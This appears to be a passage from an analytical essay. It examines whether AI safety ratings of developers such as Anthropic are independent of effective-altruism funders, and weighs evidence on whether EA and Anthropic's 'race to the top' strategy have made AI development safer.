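- David Krueger started the public statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. He was also a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute.
- Robert Trager works at GovAI, the research organisation that published Williams and Freund's analysis of the RSP.
- Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.
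- Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and chairs a committee of a Chinese AI association.

The other two, Tegan Maharaj and Sharon Li, are academics who work on responsible AI and machine learning.

The biographies cover jobs and prizes but not research grants or shareholdings. FLI's 2026 survey asked each company to describe its outside testers' financial and governance ties to the company and their commercial dependence on it. FLI could easily publish the same details about its own reviewers and directors.

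METR has a good test for deciding what to disclose. Its staff write down every detail of a possible conflict of interest and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. By that standard, FLI should mention Tallinn's investment wherever it publishes Anthropic's grade, because many readers who learned of it would at first trust the grade somewhat less, even if they later decided the investment had made no difference.

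### Whether the money favours Anthropic

The social scientist Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that financial and staffing ties undermine the evaluators' claim to independence. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator had a name like "Cleaner Futures".

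The comparison is fair about public trust, and Bak-Coleman says perception is part of the point. It is weaker as evidence about the scores, because Tallinn and Moskovitz fund groups that want people to worry more about AI, whereas an oil investor who funds an environmental charity usually wants people to worry less about oil. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reposted a *New York Times* report in which Moskovitz, whose Anthropic stake was expected to be worth billions, worries that the company is moving too fast for society to control.

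Some donors have put their stakes into charitable vehicles, as Bak-Coleman expects defenders to point out. This removes the donors' personal profit, but it can give the charities a stronger interest in the share price. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's next wave of money depends on two stock market listings. Coefficient Giving also awarded a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which helped METR test OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could therefore object that an investor in its main rival had paid for some of the scrutiny.

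Existing rules don't fully protect raters' independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR, has a written standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed and doesn't cover pending job offers. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report for fear of losing future access. METR has the most access to lose at Anthropic, yet in its October review it still sharply criticised the company's risk report.

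The raters' other decisions give little sign that money protected Anthropic. SaferAI cut Anthropic's score in October 2024. FAR.AI, which has the most funders with Anthropic shares, rated it level with OpenAI. Elon Musk funded FLI's first grant programme, but his company xAI got an F in the latest index. This last example is weak evidence because Musk gave the money more than ten years ago.

Low absolute marks are weaker evidence of independence than they seem. A company can benefit from a C+ if every competitor gets a lower grade, because customers and recruits mostly choose between companies. FLI also campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and Axios quoted its chair, Tegmark, as saying that the companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". This gives FLI a reason to mark down every company, including Anthropic, because bad grades help it argue that companies can't regulate themselves.

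FLI's campaign for a ban on superintelligence is better evidence that Tallinn isn't using FLI to protect his investment in Anthropic, because a ban would probably cost the company's shareholders a lot of money. But he could still favour Anthropic over its competitors while wanting them all to slow down.

### A shared view of what matters

Raters can share an outlook with the developers they rate even without financial ties. METR says it prototyped the idea of tying a developer's safeguards to its models' measured abilities, an idea many developers' policies now use. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. FLI and SaferAI both give marks for these policies, so they reward a practice that developed among people close to Anthropic.

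A rater can reasonably score developers on a practice it helped to develop, if the practice is a good one. Similarly, doctors who helped to develop a treatment may be right that hospitals should offer it. But if those doctors ranked hospitals by whether they offered it, the ranking wouldn't be independent evidence that the treatment works, and a hospital that had helped with the early trials would have an advantage.

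If this outlook explained Anthropic's lead, the lead should be largest on questions about catastrophic risks. That is roughly true of AI Lab Watch, where most of Anthropic's points come from risk assessment and safety research. But in FLI's index, the lead comes mostly from governance, openness and current harms, which many people outside EA also care about.

The criteria also contain plenty that Anthropic fails. A checklist copied from Anthropic's own practice would not have produced SaferAI's score of 34%.

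Anthropic loses first place when a rating covers a sufficiently different subject, as Stanford's transparency index does. The shared outlook probably explains little of Anthropic's narrow lead over OpenAI, which also has a detailed framework and a large safety staff. It matters more for the gap between those two and companies with different ideas about what makes AI dangerous.

### Marks for helping the rater

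Two of FLI's indicators concern its own projects: its company survey and its October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

Tegmark told Axios that companies taking part in the survey "shows that they care", but it may only show that they care about the grade. A company could also decline to support a ban for reasons unrelated to how safely it works, such as thinking the ban would be impossible to enforce. FLI has a better case for the survey, since the answers give reviewers facts they can't find elsewhere, but those facts already count towards other indicators.

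Answering the survey has little direct effect on a company's scores. If reviewers weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally, raising the survey indicator from an F to an A would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. Anthropic and OpenAI both answered, so the indicator can't explain the gap between them. The only ranking it could easily have decided is fifth place, where Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

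SaferAI has a similar problem with G42. Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which then came third. Campos was also the lead author of the scheme from which SaferAI took its criteria, so G42 had help from the people who set the criteria for rating it.

SaferAI's help may well have improved G42's policy, which is what SaferAI wants its ratings to do. But G42's third place can't show that a company would reach the same standard without help, and SaferAI was partly grading its own work. Having an outside grader assess G42's framework would have solved most of the problem. Readers can at least check SaferAI's published reasons for G42's marks, and the paper discloses the help in its main results as well as its methods.

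### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last in FLI's 2026 index, told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so its business customers can adapt the models and add the safety controls they need. The company said it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models which outsiders can examine are a check on that power.

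Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. FLI asks whether a company stops users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and no developer can guarantee that once the model's weights are public. The five companies in the index best known for releasing weights are Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, and none of them scored above a D+.

But open weights don't explain most of Mistral's result. The other four also release weights and scored higher. Mistral still hasn't published the safety framework it promised, and a company with open models can still write one, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey. If the panel had given Mistral the same B- as Anthropic for Current Harms, its overall score would have risen from 0.33 to about 0.78, enough for seventh place out of nine.

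A rater who shared Mistral's worry about concentrated power would judge many of the same facts differently. AI Lab Watch gave companies credit for keeping some research on more capable models private. This rater might deduct points for that, and for Anthropic's decision to give its most capable cyber model only to organisations it trusts. The rater would award points for releasing weights, and would probably rank Anthropic well below first.

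A rater who cared most about present harms might change the top of the ranking less. On FLI's Current Harms grades alone, Anthropic is still first with a B-, while Meta drops from fourth to below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But FLI acknowledges that this domain leaves out a lot, including damage to education and the environment. A rater could also decide that Anthropic's reported link to the Minab school strike outweighs any number of good benchmark results, and might then rank the company near the bottom.

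### What would count as evidence of bias

A tie between a rater and a company gives people a reason to check a score, but the score could still be right. A difference in scores that the companies' conduct or documents can't explain would be evidence of bias.

FLI holds some of the most useful data and could publish each reviewer's grades, without names, next to a declaration of that reviewer's grants, investments and past jobs. If reviewers with ties to Anthropic or its investors put Anthropic much further ahead of OpenAI than the other reviewers did, that would be a warning sign, though not proof, because there are only seven reviewers. Nobody can compare grades from before and after Tallinn's investment, because he invested more than three years before the first index.

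To check SaferAI's ratings, a second team without ties to AI companies or EA funders could mark the same passages with the company names removed. Some markers would recognise Anthropic's wording, but comparing the two sets of marks would still show whether Anthropic's fell more than other companies'. The team could also choose its own weights, which would help to separate favouritism in the marking from a shared view about what deserves marks.

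Anyone can already do a simpler check by looking through SaferAI's published reasons to see whether Anthropic ever got a higher mark than a competitor for much the same promise.

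## Whether a higher score can be credited to effective altruism

Anthropic's lead over its rivals doesn't show how much effective altruism (EA) improved the company's safety. The effect could be larger than the lead, because rivals have adopted some of the same practices, or close to zero, because the founders might have been almost as careful without EA. The best evidence that EA made a difference is the history of safety frameworks, a practice that people close to the movement helped develop and that twelve companies have now adopted.

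It is harder to say whether the world is safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that a leading company speeds up all the others, and none of the ratings measures that effect.

### The effect and the gap

The causal effect of EA on a company is the difference between how safe the company is with EA's involvement and how safe it would have been without it. FLI's reviewers can grade only how safe the company is, because there is no version of Anthropic without EA's involvement to compare it with. Medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug either, so they give the drug to a random half of a large group and compare the averages. Only one frontier developer has strong EA ties today, so there is no group to average over.

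The answer also depends on what "without EA" means. Removing only the early investors might have changed little. Jaan Tallinn, one of them, thinks the founders could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He has an interest in saying so, since it makes his own investment look harmless, but Anthropic's later success at raising money makes it believable. He adds that investors known for caring about safety may have helped with recruiting. Removing the movement's ideas would be a much bigger change. Amodei wrote for GiveWell's blog four years before he started working on AI, and nobody knows what he would have done without those ideas.

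An invented example shows how little the gap between two companies reveals. Suppose Anthropic scores 2.6 on FLI's scale and a rival scores 2.3.

| Scenario | Anthropic without EA | Rival without EA | Effect on Anthropic | Effect on rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival copied Anthropic | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The founders were careful anyway | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The gap is 0.3 in both cases. It equals the effect on Anthropic, minus the effect on the rival, plus whatever gap would have existed without EA:

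- Copying: 0.8 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.3
- Careful founders: 0.1 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.3

So the gap understates the effect in the first case and overstates it in the second. The effect could even be negative if, for instance, founders who trust their own good intentions accept looser rules than they otherwise would.

Anthropic is aiming for something like the first case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes other companies to match it. If this worked perfectly, Anthropic would have no lead. Its lead in FLI's index has shrunk since 2024, which is what would happen if the strategy were succeeding, but rivals could also have improved for their own reasons.

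### Other explanations for the lead

Anthropic's founders might have cared about safety even without EA. Amodei describes starting out as a biologist, moving into AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up medical research, and working on its risks by 2016. He doesn't mention EA in this account, but his interest in GiveWell came before his work on AI. The movement could have shaped his worries, or the same temperament could have led him to both GiveWell and AI safety. His account isn't enough to tell which, and Anthropic has had reasons to play down its connection to EA since FTX collapsed.

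Business customers may also pay for caution, as Amodei has said, but sometimes they want less of it. Anthropic decided to stop offering "zero data retention", under which it doesn't store what business customers send to its models, and then reversed the decision. Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic and resigned about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), cites the reversal there as a case of safety policy giving way to competition. Stored data presumably helps a company spot misuse, so a customer who wants a reliable model may still pay for less oversight of it.

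Companies lose marks for releasing model weights, which helps to explain why Meta and Mistral score lower than Anthropic. But it can't explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind also score lower, because they keep their best models closed too.

Money also seems a poor explanation for Anthropic's higher scores. A rich company can afford more people to test models and write risk reports, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. But Anthropic already led the Cambridge review in October 2023, when it was a small start-up, and DeepMind has never ranked first, although Google is far richer.

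That leaves the founders and the customers as serious alternative explanations for a higher score. If Anthropic hired more careful people and many of them came from EA, their caution is part of EA's effect rather than a third alternative. A study that adjusted for that caution would remove some of the effect it was trying to measure.

### Comparing companies, and OpenAI with its past

If EA ties make developers safer, those with stronger ties should score higher. Three companies have had enough contact with the movement to test this.

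| Company | EA ties | FLI, December 2024 | FLI, July 2026 | SaferAI, March 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | 2.13 | 2.66 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | Strong until 2023 | 1.32 | 2.28 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | A few staff, one early investor | 1.55 | 2.01 | 20% | 21% |

Anthropic ranks first in every column, but OpenAI ranks above DeepMind in only two of the four. Three companies can be ranked in six different orders, so even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six.

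OpenAI's scores also count against crediting EA. OpenAI scored below DeepMind in FLI's first index, a year after its EA-linked directors left, and above DeepMind later. If EA influence had raised OpenAI's score and then faded after the directors left, the order would have been reversed. EA might still have had a lasting effect through staff or habits that remained, but in that case the scores can't show when the effect began or ended.

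A before-and-after test for OpenAI would need several scores on one scale from before November 2023, and nobody was producing them. The closest substitute is the Cambridge review of October 2023. Four companies appear in both that review and FLI's first index, in the same order: Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta. So OpenAI's relative position didn't visibly drop. But the two assessments used different criteria, and the review compared documents that OpenAI wrote while the old directors were still in place.

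OpenAI's FLI score then rose by 0.96 between the first edition and the latest, compared with 0.53 for Anthropic and 0.46 for DeepMind. OpenAI appears to have improved the most after people linked to effective altruism had left its board, but much of that rise came between the first two editions, when FLI also changed the index, and new laws were pushing every company to publish more.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust allows another rough comparison. Two of the three trustees with EA careers have left since March 2025, while the company's FLI score has barely changed. Either the trustees' backgrounds had little to do with the score, or any effect of their departure takes longer to appear.

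### What spread to other companies

EA's influence is easier to see in the history of the safety framework than in any of these scores. Holden Karnofsky says he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy and pitch it to companies, well before he joined Anthropic. They wanted to give developers a reason to prepare safeguards in time, and to try out practices that governments could later require. Karnofsky has found that lawmakers care a great deal about whether a practice is workable, so they can more easily require something companies already do.

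Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Williams and Freund write that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If that is right, EA helped raise scores at many companies, and Anthropic's lead over its rivals leaves out EA's effect on the rivals' scores.

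Some of that effect may have had little to do with Anthropic. Karnofsky and METR were promoting the idea themselves, so another company might have gone first. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's strategy, notes that OpenAI's and DeepMind's frameworks resemble Anthropic's, but that large labs facing similar regulatory pressure could have arrived at similar policies separately. Governments did press them, around the UK's 2023 summit and again at Seoul the next year. The essay points out that this makes the race to the top hard to disprove, since similar policies would appear whether or not companies copied each other.

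Amodei describes one way that copying might work. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that candidates may mention the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much it matters to recruits.

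Some of Anthropic's critics accept that spillover has happened. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but lists among its merits that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. This is stronger evidence than the same claim from Amodei because it works against the critic's own case. Competitors can also copy Anthropic when it weakens its commitments, as Williams and Freund feared they would after it dropped its pause commitment.

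### Adding up the world's risk

Every rating grades each company separately. FLI's reviewers have accused Anthropic of racing, but its index has no indicator for how much a company's existence speeds up other developers.

Suppose three companies each have a 1.0% chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes one is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3.0%. A fourth company then enters and sets such a good example that all four have a 0.8% chance. The total is now 1 − 0.992⁴, or about 3.2%. The risk from each of the original companies has fallen by a fifth, and each would deserve a better grade, but the overall risk has risen slightly. To keep the total at 3.0%, the risk from each company would have to fall to about 0.75%.

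Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

| Scenario | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Three companies at 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Four companies at 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Three companies at 0.8% and a newcomer at 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Four companies at 1.0% | 3.9% |

In the last row, a less careful company takes the fourth place and sets no example. Anthropic helps if such a company would otherwise have taken its place (3.2% against 3.9%), but not if the place would have stayed empty (3.2% against 3.0%).

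The example also leaves out speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by Carlsmith that includes it. A developer's safety range is the highest level of capability it could handle safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. Safety research extends the range, ordinary AI research advances the frontier, and development becomes unsafe once the frontier passes the range. Evaluations are meant to give the developer enough warning to hold back.

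Anthropic does both kinds of research. Its published safety work may extend the range for every developer, while its models advance the frontier and put pressure on rivals to do the same. AI Lab Watch gave points for the safety research, but a company that advanced the frontier faster than it extended the range would lose almost no points in any of the three ratings.

### The case for a careful company at the frontier

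Amodei makes the fullest published case that Anthropic has reduced the world's risk. He argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how developers train their models, test them and hold them back. Several companies can build powerful AI, and a careful one can publish safety methods that others adopt, attract people whom rivals also want, explain the risks to the public and press for regulation. He concludes that Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be without the company.

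In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that staying out of the field would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the field to authoritarian powers. Defenders of the company often argue similarly that if everyone who worries about AI refused to work at the frontier, the people left building it would be those who worry less.

Anthropic has also begun to slow its own development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls the six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely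 more than a few months apart. Both steps delay Anthropic's work in a close competition, but they are recent and the company can abandon them.

Another argument, made by Karnofsky, is that the leading company is in the best position to ask everyone to stop, because a company that looks likely to lose has an obvious motive for asking. Events since September give this argument some support. When Amodei proposed slowing down, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf. But they risked little by agreeing in public, and Karpf doubts that the industry should be left to regulate itself at all.

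Game theory gives a more precise reason to want people with EA's concerns in charge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from pausing to racing at full speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Evenly matched firms pause when they are just above the threshold but race when they are far above it. One reason may be that each further step in the model adds no more danger than the one before. Under some conditions they never stop racing, but the range of those conditions is smaller if the firms also count losses to society. This result is about firms in general, though, and Anthropic can't make its rivals count those losses.

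Critics such as Mowshowitz reply that by competing for first place in the race to the top, Anthropic draws others into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If the industry's best practices are still far from good enough, as he believes, the safety gains don't make up for this. He also notes Amodei's concession that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could have kept some of the benefit while pushing the frontier less.

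In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that good choices by American companies could make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. On that view, six weeks is a step in the right direction but much too short.

### The case that it made things worse

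Zarkesh, who has worked at Anthropic, argues that the company sped up the AI race. He says it advanced the frontier itself, put pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself, and helped Chinese developers, who trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a technique called distillation.

He describes how Anthropic's strategy loosened over time. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. If employees believe that the world is safer with Anthropic ahead, almost any compromise that keeps it ahead can look altruistic. His letter is fair to the company, since he gives it a great deal of credit for its safety research, its outside evaluators and the training delay.

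Zarkesh worries even more about cooperation. Anthropic justifies its place at the frontier partly by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so it has a reason to keep thinking badly of them. He thinks its hostile view of OpenAI and China has already made agreements harder to reach. He contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to publish figures on how well its base models predict text, with no promise that others would follow. Companies guard this measure of progress closely, but it could help them agree on a common pace. Zarkesh acknowledges that OpenAI may also favour the measure because it suits the company.

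Theoretical work on races gives some support to the claim that an extra competitor is dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. A firm that cuts safety encourages the others to do the same.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the fear of catastrophe may not stop firms from racing. If a disaster would hurt the winner and the losers equally, a firm gains no protection by letting someone else win. The disaster, however terrible, then has no effect on the choice between going first and going second, and the firm races because it fears being beaten. This argument can also be used to defend Anthropic, because it implies that the other firms would have raced without it.

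Nate Soares, a longtime critic of the AI companies, objects to defending a developer by comparing it with its competitors. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who builds it for that reason must do everything they can to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary.

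Amodei's five proposals for federal legislation, which include speed limits on self-improving AI, are a partial answer. But Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In October, Mowshowitz judged that a leaked draft bill from the company wasn't clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. A month later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

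The most interesting reply to the racing objection is about timing. In his September essay, Amodei says it made little sense to slow down in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Today's models are much more useful to study, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, any speed-up in Anthropic's early years only took away time that was of little use for alignment research.

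This reply works only for research that needs powerful models. Reaching those models sooner also takes away years that legislators, security engineers and diplomats could have used. The reply doesn't apply to the present either, when by Amodei's own account time is valuable and Anthropic is at or near the front. CA23 expects the company to have less than a month's lead to spend on alignment. If so, Anthropic can't pause for long on its own, and most of the benefit has to come from persuading others.

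Both sides also have to apply the same standard when they credit EA and when they blame it. Someone who says that Amodei and his colleagues would have been careful without EA can't easily blame EA for the company they built, because they would probably have built that without EA too. Similarly, Amodei's earlier work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI probably did a lot to speed up the field, but nobody has shown that he did it because of EA. Anyone who credits EA with Anthropic's caution also has to accept that EA is partly responsible for Anthropic's speed.

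The disagreement depends mainly on how much later today's models would have arrived without Anthropic, and on whether another company would have taken its place. Neither side has answered either question with measurements.

### Studies that would do better than ratings

An experiment can test the incentives directly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The researchers varied how much private risk the unsafe choice could carry and found that falling behind drove people to choose it. A follow-up could add a player to some groups and have that player always choose safety in half of those groups. This would separate the effect of a good example from the effect of one more competitor,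 which nobody can do by watching Anthropic. Because the players would be volunteers with small sums at stake, the result would show the direction of the pressure but not its strength between real companies.

Researchers could also trace individual practices through the dated versions of companies' policies, recording who introduced each practice, who adopted it next and whether a law already required it. Shared wording would suggest that a company copied a practice rather than developed it independently. Most importantly, researchers would compare how quickly other companies adopted Anthropic's practices with how quickly they adopted those from elsewhere, such as G42's risk committee or OpenAI's standing safety advisory group. If Anthropic's practices spread no faster, there would be little sign of a race to the top.

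Anthropic could run a randomised test of Amodei's recruiting story. It would randomise practices because there are too few rival companies to randomise. The company could list twenty practices that its rivals lack, choose ten at random, and ask new recruits to mention only those ten to the employers they turned down. After a year, an outside group would check which of the twenty the rivals had adopted.

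To measure the racing effect, researchers need to know how long companies test their models before release. They could check whether OpenAI and Google spent less time testing when an Anthropic model had just overtaken theirs than when they were ahead. Shorter tests would match the laboratory result and quantify a harm that ratings leave out. Companies rarely publish their testing dates, but evaluators working inside them could collect these under their existing access agreements.

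EA's contribution is the hardest part to isolate, and doing so probably requires interviews and internal records. Investigators could look at a few important decisions, such as the first Responsible Scaling Policy, the refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the six-week delay, and find out who proposed each one, who resisted it and what the alternative was. METR has the access to do this, but it helped develop the idea behind the first policy, so someone else should study that policy.

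Investigators could also present staff at several companies with the same hypothetical launch decisions, randomly varying details such as test results and a rival's release date, and ask whether they would delay. If employees with EA ties were no more willing to delay than colleagues in similar jobs at the same company, it would be harder to argue that the movement changes what its members do at AI companies.
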